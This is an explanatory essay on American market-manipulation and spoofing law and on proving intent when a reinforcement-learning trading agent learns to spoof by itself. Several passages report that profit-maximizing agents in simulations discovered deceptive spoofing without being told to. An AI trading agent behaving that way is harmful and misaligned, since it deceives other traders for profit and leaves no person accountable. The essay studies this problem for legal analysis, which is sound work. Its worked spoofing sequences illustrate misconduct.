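# Proving manipulative intent when a trading agent learns manipulation by itself

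## Order books, spoofing and trading agents that learn

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply and demand, or pushes a price away from where honest trading would put it. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders, intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them, and uses the impression they leave to get a better deal in the opposite direction. The United States outlawed spoofing by name in 2010 and defined it by the trader's intent to cancel. Computer programs now place many of the orders that raise the question of intent, and some of those programs learn their strategies from experience.

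Suppose two trading programs send identical orders to the same exchange at the same times. A programmer wrote the first to deceive, with an instruction to post a large order, wait until a small order on the other side has traded, and then withdraw the large one. Nobody wrote that instruction into the second program, which learned the pattern when its owner trained it in a simulated market with profit as the only goal. Other traders lose the same money to both, but under a rule that requires intent, a court could hold the first programmer liable and might find nobody to hold liable for the second program. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) found that a simple profit-maximizing agent in a simulated market learned to spoof by itself.

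### The order book

According to *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of all limit orders still waiting. A limit order is an offer to buy up to a stated quantity at a stated price or lower, or to sell at a stated price or higher. It waits until another order trades against it (a "fill") or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best offers in the book.

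The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the best bid, the lowest price among the waiting sell orders is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Orders at the best price usually trade first, with the oldest going first when prices are equal. A seller who uses a market order gets the best bid immediately, while one who posts a limit order at the best ask gets a higher price, but only if a buyer accepts it.

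Traders can watch the book change, and many of them look there for hints about the next price move. One simple summary is the volume imbalance:

volume imbalance = (V_bid − V_ask) / (V_bid + V_ask)

Here V_bid and V_ask are the numbers of shares at the best bid and the best ask. The imbalance lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the two are equal. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas call a book buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

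Whether the book is buy-heavy or sell-heavy correlates with what other traders do next. In April 2023, buy market orders for Apple shares reached the Nasdaq exchange about 0.53 times a second while the book was buy-heavy and 0.06 times a second while it was sell-heavy. A waiting sell order therefore had almost nine times as many chances to fill in the buy-heavy book. The buy orders were smaller in the buy-heavy book, however, so the number of shares bought per second was only a little under four times as high. For Microsoft and Tesla, they were so much smaller that buyers took fewer shares per second from a buy-heavy book than from a sell-heavy one. For a trader with one small order to fill, the number of incoming orders probably matters more than the number of shares.

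Cartea and colleagues attribute the pattern to what traders infer from new orders. If a large buy order joins the best bid and no similar order arrives on the ask side, traders take it as good news about the asset and buy before the price rises.

### A spoofing sequence

In an invented example, the best bid for a share is $20.00, for 100 shares, and the best ask is $20.05, for 300. A trader wants to sell 100 shares. A market order would bring in $2,000 immediately. Instead the trader posts a genuine limit order to sell the shares at $20.04, which becomes the new best ask. The trader then posts an order to buy 900 shares at $20.00, hoping that it will never fill. Somebody else takes the volume of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise, and buys the 100 shares at $20.04. The trader then cancels the order for 900.

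| Moment | Best bid | Best ask | Volume imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trader arrives | 100 at $20.00 | 300 at $20.05 | −0.50 |
| Small sell order in place | 100 at $20.00 | 100 at $20.04 | 0 |
| Large buy order added | 1,000 at $20.00 | 100 at $20.04 | 0.82 |
| Small sell order filled | 1,000 at $20.00 | 300 at $20.05 | 0.54 |
| Large buy order cancelled | 100 at $20.00 | 300 at $20.05 | −0.50 |

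The sale brought in $2,004, which is $4 more than the market order would have. The book ends as it began. The gain is small, but a program can repeat the sequence all day, and can also reverse it, using a small buy order and a large sell order.

The danger for the spoofer is that the large order fills. The 100 shares already waiting at $20.00 give some cover, since they trade first, but a sudden seller of 1,000 shares would leave the trader owning 900 unwanted ones. Placing the large order a step or two behind the best price is safer. In four weeks of euro–dollar trading on the platform LMAX in 2021, more than 90 percent of fills took place at the best prices, according to *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024). (An order further back does not enter the imbalance formula above, which counts only the best prices, but anyone who looks deeper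 into the book can still see it.)

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described a sequence of this kind in a 2022 decision against Diego Urra, who traded futures on Italian government bonds. Leonard, Haas and Pegden (2024), in *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations*, examined the exchange's data for the day in question, 28 June 2016, and found one stretch that fits. An order to sell 90 contracts went in, and 30 of them sold at once. About eight seconds later, an order to buy 444 contracts went in two price steps below the best bid. The midpoint between bid and ask moved up, the rest of the sell order filled, and Urra cancelled the buy order. The episode took about 12 seconds. Urra denied any abusive strategy, said the orders were meant to hedge risk from client business, and took the case to a tribunal.

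Spoofing doesn't work on traders who ignore the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market in which some programs priced their orders from their own estimate of the asset's value, while others also made forecasts from recent orders. With enough forecasters present, a spoofer could push the price up by keeping a large buy order just behind the best bid. The simulation shows that fake demand can move the price, which the Nasdaq figures cannot show because genuine demand could produce both the imbalance in the book and the buying that follows. In most of the simulated markets with a spoofer, forecasting remained worthwhile for some programs, so those markets remained vulnerable to spoofing.

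A cancellation alone proves very little, because honest traders also cancel nearly all their orders. A market maker, who earns the spread by offering both to buy and to sell, has to withdraw and re-price orders whenever the market moves. Other traders cancel because news arrives, their holdings change, or they wanted to trade immediately or not at all.

Traders routinely cancel orders, often within a fraction of a second, so neither cancelling nor cancelling quickly identifies a spoofer. According to *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013), published by the American stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), only 3 to 4 percent of the volume that traders displayed in US company stocks ended in a trade. On LMAX, traders cancelled about 99.9 percent of limit orders. In the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* data for large US stocks, 57 percent of all cancellations in the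 last quarter of 2025 came within a tenth of a second of the order. Leonard and colleagues write that a spoofing case depends on whether the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order.

### Written rules and learned policies

A person writes the steps of a conventional trading program, and those steps can reveal its purpose. Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose spoofing conviction an American appeals court upheld in 2017, used software that cancelled its large orders after a set time, once the small orders had filled, or as soon as any one of the large orders filled. It is hard to think of an honest use for the last rule, since most people who post an order want it to fill.

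A reinforcement learning agent learns a strategy through practice instead of following written steps. Its builder decides what information it receives, what it can do and what counts as success, but leaves the strategy open. The information at a given moment is called the state. In the model that Cartea and colleagues use, the state consists of the number of shares a market maker holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. An action is one of the moves available in that state, such as posting a limit order on one side of the book. None of the available actions is labelled spoofing. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number calculated from a formula the builder chose. In this model, the reward is the market maker's gain in wealth minus a penalty for the risk of holding too many shares.

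The policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest total reward over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count for a little more than later ones. Because the sum matters more than any single reward, a policy can take a loss at one step if later steps more than make up for it.

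The agent searches by trial and error, acting more or less at random at first. In one common method, Q-learning, the computer keeps a table with a number for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the total reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each trial, the computer moves the number part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state.

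Suppose the agent buys 100 shares and the purchase itself earns nothing, but the table already assigns a value of $4 to holding those shares in a market full of buyers. If each trial closes a tenth of the gap between the number for "buy" and $4, that number rises from zero to $0.40 after one trial, $0.76 after two, and close to $4 after many. Buying acquires a high value because of what it makes possible a moment later. Once the numbers have settled, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest number in each state. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which has so many internal numbers that nobody can read them as instructions.

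As early as 2015, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard treated spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem in *Learning Unfair Trading* to work out what encourages traders to manipulate.

The two programs differ mainly in the evidence they leave for an investigator. Coscia's rules could be read directly. In a learned policy, an investigator finds, at best, a high number next to "post a large buy order" in some state. The number shows that the action earned high rewards in training, but not why it did or whether anybody at the firm knew.

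### Mental states and standards of proof

Lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. American courts often take definitions of these states from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute.

Purpose and knowledge are the most culpable mental states, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021). A person acts with purpose when they consciously desire the result, like a trader who posts the 900-share order so that others will misread demand. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A head of trading has knowledge, for example, if they have watched the program mislead other traders every day for a month and leave it on because the profits are good.

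Recklessness is a less culpable mental state. It is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards (American Law Institute, 2021, summarizing *Borden*). For example, a firm would be reckless if its tests turned up suspicious patterns and it released the program anyway.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, an overview of federal criminal law for members of Congress, describes negligence as failing to perceive a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have perceived. That would cover a firm that ran no tests when any sensible firm would have run some. Strict liability requires no state of mind, so sending the orders is enough.

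Futures law does not follow this ladder exactly. Scopino (2016), a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes ordinary intent, which means doing the act deliberately, from specific intent, which means wanting a particular result from it. His paper, *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, also collects definitions of recklessness that are looser than the one in the Model Penal Code. Some courts find recklessness where the danger was so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it, even if the defendant did not. Under that definition, a firm that never looked at what its learning agent was doing might still count as reckless.

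Whichever state of mind a rule requires, some person must have had it. A program is not a person in American law, and a company's state of mind has to come from the people who act for it. Scopino concludes that claims requiring scienter (a guilty state of mind) fail if a trading system manipulates a market by itself and no human intended this or recklessly ignored the risk.

The standard of proof depends on the proceeding. A criminal prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence, including the state of mind, beyond a reasonable doubt. A plaintiff in a civil suit usually has to prove the elements of the claim only by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that they are more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this as the normal civil standard in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). A regulator that seeks a fine or a trading ban generally has to meet the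 same civil standard, but the state of mind it must prove varies with the rule. The CFTC must prove specific intent in a price-manipulation case and at least recklessness in a case of manipulation by fraud, but it doesn't have to prove any state of mind when a firm has failed to register.

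## What intent means in American manipulation law

Two American statutes prohibit market manipulation, and neither defines it. The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and the CFTC enforces it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares and other securities, and the SEC enforces it. Congress and the two agencies wrote the prohibitions at different times and required different mental states for them, so the same orders can make a trader liable under one rule but not another.

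### Futures and swaps

Section 6(c)(3) of the Commodity Exchange Act makes it unlawful to manipulate, or attempt to manipulate, the price of a swap or commodity. The CFTC's Rule 180.2 repeats those words without explaining them. The explanation comes from older cases, which the CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) boils down to four elements:

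1. The accused was able to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. Such an "artificial" price existed.
4. The accused caused it.

The rule requires specific intent, so recklessness is not enough. It extends to manipulation without any fraud, such as buying up most of the available wheat and then squeezing the people who have promised to deliver some, and the CFTC wanted the intent requirement as a safeguard for legitimate trading. To prove an attempt, the CFTC has to show only the intent and some act towards carrying it out.

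The artificial price is often the hardest element to prove, because nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been. The CFTC says that in some cases the artificial price follows from the trader's conduct, so little economic analysis is needed. The exchange operator CME Group objected that this treats separate elements as one.

Congress added a broader prohibition in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFTC implemented it as Rule 180.1, which prohibits "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud. The CFTC defines conduct as reckless if it "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that it is very hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. The CFTC doesn't have to prove actual knowledge or any effect on the price. The rule doesn't cover negligence or honest mistakes.

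The Dodd-Frank Act also banned three disruptive practices on exchanges. One is spoofing, which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The others are "violating bids or offers", which means trading at a worse price than the best one available, and disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets its settlement price. The CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), sets a different mental-state requirement for each practice. Violating bids or offers requires no proof of intent or recklessness, so *Deterring Disruption* (Kluchenek, 2013) calls it a strict-liability offence. Disregard for orderly trading in the closing period requires at least recklessness. Spoofing requires intent "beyond recklessness", because a person cannot intend to cancel an order by being careless about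 it.

Industry groups asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent for spoofing as well, meaning a wish to mislead other traders and profit from it. The CFTC refused because the statute mentions only the intent to cancel. A single order can count as spoofing, and a partial fill does not excuse the trader. The CFTC's guidance exempts cancellations made as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

A firm that releases a learning agent despite suspicious test results may well be reckless, but recklessness is not enough to violate the spoofing ban, so the one rule written for spoofing might not cover the firm. Rule 180.1 might still apply if the CFTC can show that the agent's orders amounted to a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud.

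### Shares and other securities

Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or the appearance of it, or that raises or lowers the price, if the trader acts "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Someone who pushes up a share price to collect on a private contract, and does not care whether anybody else buys, does not have that purpose. A private plaintiff must also prove that the defendant took part willfully and that the plaintiff traded at a price the manipulation had affected.

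Section 10(b) is the general prohibition on "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 puts it into effect. The rule's text prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements and deceitful practices, but doesn't mention a mental state. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough, because "manipulative" is a term of art for intentional or willful conduct designed to deceive investors. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough. Appeals courts have generally accepted it, and in 1998 one allowed a claim based on reckless participation in a market manipulation.

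| Rule | Mental state in a civil case | Must the price have moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation (Rule 180.2) | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes, except for an attempt |
| Manipulation by fraud (Rule 180.1) | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Spoofing ban | Intent to cancel before execution | No |
| Section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Yes, or there must be real or apparent active trading |
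| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Scienter, which for most courts includes recklessness | No |

In a criminal case, the prosecutor must also prove willfulness. *United States v. Phillips* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, involved a charge under Rule 180.1. Recklessness would have been enough for a civil penalty under that rule, but the jury had to find that the defendant intended to defraud and knew that the conduct was unlawful.

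### Cancelling, moving a price and deceiving

These rules involve three intentions that are easy to confuse: to cancel an order, to move a price, and to deceive. The spoofer who posted an order for 900 shares in order to sell 100 had all three, but it is possible to have only one.

An engineer at a trading firm sends a small buy order, far below the market price, to check a new connection, and withdraws it a second later. The engineer meant to cancel from the start but had no wish to move the price or mislead anyone. Read literally, the spoofing ban covers this order. The exemption for good-faith cancellations doesn't clearly apply, because it protects attempts to trade and the engineer wasn't trying to trade. The CFTC would probably not bring the case, but the engineer would be relying more on the agency's good judgment than on the wording of the statute.

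A central bank may announce that its currency is too weak and that it will keep buying until the exchange rate recovers. The bank buys only to move the price, but it cancels no orders and deceives nobody, since every trader knows who is buying and why. The trial judge in *Phillips* told the jury that a transaction is not manipulative when the market fully understands its terms and purposes.

Deception can also occur without a change in price. For example, the owner of a little-traded stock might use two brokerage accounts to sell shares to himself at yesterday's price, so that the stock looks popular. Section 9(a)(1) of the Exchange Act prohibits such trades if their purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading.

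The spoofing ban depends on the intent to cancel an order, Rule 180.2 on the intent to move a price to an artificial level, and Rules 180.1 and 10b-5 on deception, so evidence of one is not automatically evidence of another. A prosecutor who proves that a trader always meant to cancel has established the mental state for spoofing, but proving fraud also requires an argument about what other traders would believe.

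### When every trade is real

Open-market manipulation moves a price through real trades, without any false statement. The spoofing ban does not cover it, because the trader wants the orders to fill. In *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, Beville and Rahill (2025) count it among the cases where it is especially hard to prove that a price did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Two appeals in New York, 34 years apart, show how much such cases depend on evidence of intent.

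The speculator Ivan Boesky told John Mulheren, a trader in New York, on the telephone that he would not pay more than $45 for Gulf & Western stock and that "it would be great if it traded at 45". Mulheren replied, "I understand." Shortly afterwards, on 17 October 1985, Mulheren bought 75,000 shares in six minutes, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Seven minutes later Boesky and the investor Carl Icahn sold 6.7 million shares back to the company at $45. The company had agreed to pay Boesky the price of the last trade on the exchange. A jury convicted Mulheren.

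In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the Second Circuit reversed the conviction because the evidence of intent was too thin. The judges had "misgivings" about whether buying shares solely to affect the price was a crime at all, but assumed for the sake of argument that it was. Boesky's remark could have been an ordinary tip, and the prosecution had not proved that Mulheren knew about Boesky's holding or his demand for $45. Mulheren's firm lost $64,406 on the day's trades, and manipulators don't usually aim to lose money. His last order was for 25,000 shares, when 5,000 would have been enough to raise the price to $45.

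Neil Phillips left much better evidence of his intent. His hedge fund had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January 2018. Early on 26 December 2017, while American and European markets were closed, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand, and wrote that the aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in just under an hour, which brought the rate from about 12.58 to 12.499. Phillips then told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price. A defence expert suggested that the fund might have wanted the rand itself, to replace the currency exposure it would lose once the option paid out. The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in September 2025.

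The court, quoting one of its earlier decisions, wrote that intent is sometimes "the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation". Phillips wanted the jury to convict only if deception had been the sole purpose of the trades. The trial judge had used a looser test, under which the trades were lawful if they would have taken place at the same times and in the same amounts without the intent to deceive, even if the trader also hoped to mislead somebody.

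Suppose a fund wants $40 million worth of rand as an investment but buys $100 million worth because the larger purchase will trigger an option. Under the sole-purpose test, the fund can cite the $40 million it wanted as an investment and may escape liability. Under the looser "but-for" test, the purchase is manipulative because the fund would have bought less without the option. A fund that wanted the full $100 million worth at that hour anyway is not liable under either test.

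The appeals court approved the but-for instruction and called the sole-intent test inaccurate. It also said that for crimes of this type, it is usually enough that deception was one reason among several. This standard is looser than the but-for test and would cover the fund that wanted all the rand anyway. The court didn't say which of the two standards a future jury should hear, and it added to the uncertainty by describing the trial judge's instructions, taken as a whole, as almost indistinguishable from what Phillips had asked for.

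*Phillips* largely settles the doubt that *Mulheren* left, at least in New York. Asaro (2008), in *'Masri' and Open-market Manipulation Schemes*, was still citing those "misgivings" when the SEC pursued a trader and his broker over purchases near the end of the trading day.

Some courts elsewhere have required more than intent. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia did so in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* in 2001. The lender in that case could convert its loans into shares at a discount to the market price, so a lower price meant more shares. It sold borrowed shares, in effect betting that the price would fall, and the borrower accused it of driving the price down. The court considered this kind of short selling legitimate. It required proof that the lender had put inaccurate information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand, and found none.

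A company that brought a similar complaint about short selling also lost in the Second Circuit's *ATSI Communications, Inc. v. Shaar Fund, Ltd.* (2007). Short selling, even in large volumes, is not manipulative unless the seller willfully combines it with "something more" to create a false impression of what the shares are worth. In *Phillips*, the same court identified that additional element as fraudulent intent. Under the reasoning in *GFL*, a genuine sale gives the market accurate information because somebody really did sell, but under the reasoning in *Phillips*, it can send a false signal because other traders assume that the seller cares about the price.

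Other courts have come closer to the view in *Phillips*. *Koch v. SEC* (2015) concerned an investment adviser who bought thinly traded bank shares just before the close to raise their closing prices. The federal appeals court in Washington held that manipulation requires intent but not an effect on the price. In *SEC v. Lek Securities* (2017), the SEC accused a brokerage and its client Avalon, a day-trading firm, of two schemes. One was layering, and in the other Avalon's traders bought and sold shares at a loss to move the prices of related options, on which they made more than they had lost. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claim about the second scheme, which used real trades, and a jury later found Avalon liable for both. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected Avalon's argument that the SEC should have proved an artificial price.

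The CFTC lost its best-known case of this kind, *CFTC v. Wilson*, in 2018. It had sued the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, over bids for a rarely traded interest-rate futures contract. The exchange calculated the contract's daily settlement price partly from bids. DRW posted bids in the minutes that counted, which raised the settlement price and made the firm money on contracts it already held. DRW wanted to affect the price, but it also believed, with good reason, that the contract was worth more than the market thought, and it would have been happy for anyone to accept the bids. The judge found neither an artificial price nor an intent to create one. He rejected the CFTC's argument that a price is artificial just because a trader meant to influence it.

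*Wilson* and *Phillips* differ partly because they involved different legal provisions and different facts. The CFTC sued DRW for price manipulation under the law in force before the Dodd-Frank changes took effect, so it had to prove all four elements. Phillips was charged under the newer fraud provision, and the Second Circuit rejected his argument that it also required an artificial price. DRW was bidding for something it wanted at the price it bid, while Phillips had told the banker to accept whatever price was on offer.

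The Supreme Court declined to hear Phillips's appeal in June 2026 (Lambert, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, 2026), which leaves the conviction in place but does not endorse the reasoning behind it. In 2025, a judge overturned the convictions of Avraham Eisenberg, who had pushed up the price of a crypto token and borrowed heavily against it on a platform called Mango Markets. The manipulation charges failed because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. Eisenberg had also argued that the platform's code permitted everything he did. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) reports that the judge did not consider this argument relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms. The owner of a trading program probably can't rely on the argument that the exchange accepted all the program's orders,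 either.

### Whether intent should decide

The main argument for making intent decisive is that honest and dishonest traders can send identical orders. A fund with an option like Phillips's might buy the same rand to keep its exposure to the currency. Traders also hide the size of large orders by splitting them into small ones, and courts accept this as legitimate. An industry association told the CFTC that firms sometimes post a larger order than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest. A rule based only on the orders would have to ban some of this trading or permit some manipulation. Where the law is vague, requiring that the defendant knew the conduct was wrong is also fairer, because it protects people who had no reason to suspect that it was.

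An obvious objection to a rule based on intent is that it catches people who talk about their plans. Mulheren and Phillips both bought until the price reached a level that mattered to someone. Mulheren, whose telephone call was ambiguous, went free, but Phillips had explained his plan on recorded lines. If Phillips had been more discreet, he would have done the same damage to the banks that owed the $20 million. Defenders of intent can answer that this is a problem of proof, and that trades are evidence too. In *Phillips*, the court noted that the fund had dumped its rand soon after a second option paid out, and cited the unusual trading pattern that had helped to convict Coscia of spoofing.

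Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a more radical objection in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They concluded that manipulation by real trades has no objective definition. Definitions based on artificial prices, or on interference with supply and demand, failed in their view because every trade is itself part of supply and demand. The best account they could give therefore relied on intent. A trade is manipulative if the trader intends it to move the price in a certain direction, does not believe the price would otherwise move that way, and profits only from moving it.

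Fischel and Ross then argued that traders have little reason to make such trades because they usually don't profit. Suppose someone buys 1,000 shares and drives the price from $20.00 to $20.10, paying $20.05 on average. Selling them drives the price back down, and if it falls as easily as it rose, the shares also sell for $20.05 on average. The manipulator gains nothing and pays trading costs twice. A prohibition would therefore prevent little harm, while the threat of a lawsuit would discourage honest traders whose orders look the same. They concluded that the law should punish lies and fictitious trades as fraud and leave real trades alone, whatever the trader intended.

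The self-deterrence argument holds for a trader with nothing else at stake, but fails when the trader, or a friend, holds something whose value depends on the price. Boesky's companies owned about 3.4 million Gulf & Western shares, so the 25-cent rise was worth $850,000 to them, more than ten times what Mulheren's firm lost. The gap in dollars is wider in Phillips's case. Even if the fund had bought all its rand at the worst rate of the night, and selling them had pushed the rate back to 12.58, it would have lost less than $5 million to collect $20 million. Spoofers avoid this kind of loss because their large orders move the price without their having to buy anything at the higher price.

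The charge of incoherence is harder to dismiss. If an artificial price is one that somebody created with manipulative intent, and manipulative intent is the intent to create an artificial price, the definition is circular. The judge in *Wilson* rejected that reasoning. The but-for test avoids the problem, because a jury can ask whether a trade would have happened without the intent to mislead and doesn't have to decide what the right price was. In the CFTC's 2011 rulemaking, economists from the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, suggested another solution, which was to look for trades that make no economic sense by themselves, made by somebody who profits elsewhere from the price they produce. But the economists' definition still included the word "intended", and the CFTC preferred to judge each case on all its facts.

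Parts of Fischel and Ross's definition would be difficult to apply to a learning agent. An investigator with the agent's trading records and a simulated market could estimate how much of its profit came from moving the price. But the other two conditions concern what the trader intended and believed, which cannot be determined by measuring profit.

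## How prosecutors proved intent behind human-written trading programs

Nobody can observe what a trader intended, so prosecutors in spoofing cases ask juries to infer it. They have used four kinds of evidence: the trader's instructions to a programmer, the program's code, messages and testimony, and statistics about the orders. All four came up in the trial of Michael Coscia, the first person American prosecutors charged with spoofing.

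### The Coscia case

In August 2011 Coscia began trading futures with two programs that the programmer Jeremiah Park had designed for him. The appeal opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes one round of trading in copper. Coscia's software offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market (the smallest price step is 5). It then posted large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand seem to be rising towards his price, and somebody bought the five contracts. The software then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and posting sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The small bid filled, and the software cancelled the large orders.

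The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Coscia did this tens of thousands of times in ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

The records showed that he had cancelled nearly all his large orders, so the spoofing charges depended on whether he already meant to cancel when he placed them. Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms, and designed the large orders to avoid fills. The exchanges' data supported this account:

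| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders in the book for over a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

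The gap in fill rates between Coscia's small and large orders was much harder to explain than a fill rate of 0.08 percent, which would prove little by itself because cancelling is so common. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders his team had examined in that period, only Coscia cancelled small and large orders at completely different rates.

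Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could trade against them, and they sometimes put as much as $50 million at risk. Judge Kenneth Ripple wrote in the appeal opinion that the scheme was still deceitful, because Coscia placed the orders intending to cancel them and used them to create an illusion of market movement.

Before the trial, Coscia told the CFTC that the idea came from watching the screen for years and noticing that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. When the CFTC asked why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of filling, but not small ones, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a weak answer because he had commissioned the program. The owner of a learning agent could give almost the same answer truthfully, because an agent can learn the same pattern from data without anyone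 choosing when it should cancel.

The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague. The statute refers to conduct "commonly known to the trade" as spoofing and puts the words about intent to cancel in parentheses. Coscia said Congress meant to adopt the industry's definition, but the industry didn't have one. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the words in parentheses were the definition, which made industry usage irrelevant.

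Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, and argued that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The court replied that the ban clearly covered his own conduct, so he could not challenge it on behalf of a hypothetical honest trader. It added that prosecutors can charge a trader only if they believe a jury will find that the trader intended to cancel the orders when placing them. The intent requirement therefore helped the court uphold the statute. Without it, a criminal ban would need another way to distinguish Coscia from everyone else who cancels orders.

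### Lawful orders that end in cancellation

A fill-or-kill order must trade in full immediately or not at all, so anyone who sends one knows it may well be cancelled. Coscia argued that his large orders were no different. He made a similar argument about iceberg orders, which also hide the true state of supply and demand because they show the market only part of their size.

Ripple answered that traders design these orders to execute under certain conditions, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to evade execution. In *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the law firm Davis Polk considered this useful guidance because traders had worried that the ban could cover many legitimate strategies.

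Ripple also drew a less convincing line, writing that lawful traders cancel only when some later condition is met, while spoofers never intend their orders to fill. But Coscia's program also cancelled on conditions: a time limit, a fill of the small orders, or a fill of a large one. His orders differed from lawful ones in which conditions triggered cancellation. A fill-or-kill order trades if somebody wants to take the other side, and lapses if nobody does. Coscia's program cancelled his large orders when somebody started to take the other side, and the time limit cancelled them if nobody did, so they were always cancelled unless another trader was faster than the software.

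Two former JPMorgan traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, later made a subtler version of the argument. They said that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that prosecutors had shown at most an intent to cancel if the order on the other side filled. The Seventh Circuit upheld their convictions in August 2025, in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025). Almost any spoofer could have used their argument, because a spoofer no longer needs the large order once the small one fills.

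A learned policy consists entirely of conditions, so it may post a large buy order in one state and cancel it in the next. An investigator could still apply Ripple's distinction by running the agent in a simulated market, letting a seller begin to fill the large order, and checking whether the agent cancels the rest. This test would show whether the agent avoids execution, but not whether a person wanted it to.

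### Instructions to a programmer

Instructions are the most direct evidence of intent, because a trader gives them before the trading starts and often explains what the program is for. Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London, did so repeatedly in emails. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), quotes one from January 2009 in which he told a programmer that the software had to be workable "in terms of me moving the market". A few days later he wrote that when he was short, and so would profit from a fall, he wanted to "spoof" the market down. He asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders so that other traders wouldn't notice what he was doing. He also complained about "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that others were trading against those orders.

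Sarao wanted a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market price came near it. Another function placed sell orders at least three price steps away from the best offer. With this kind of software he kept several sell orders of 200 to 900 contracts in the book, when the average order was for about seven. He moved them with the market so that they stayed close without filling. On one day, according to the complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million.

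The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. No jury therefore weighed his emails in a trial of his own, but his request in them for software to spoof with is very strong evidence of intent.

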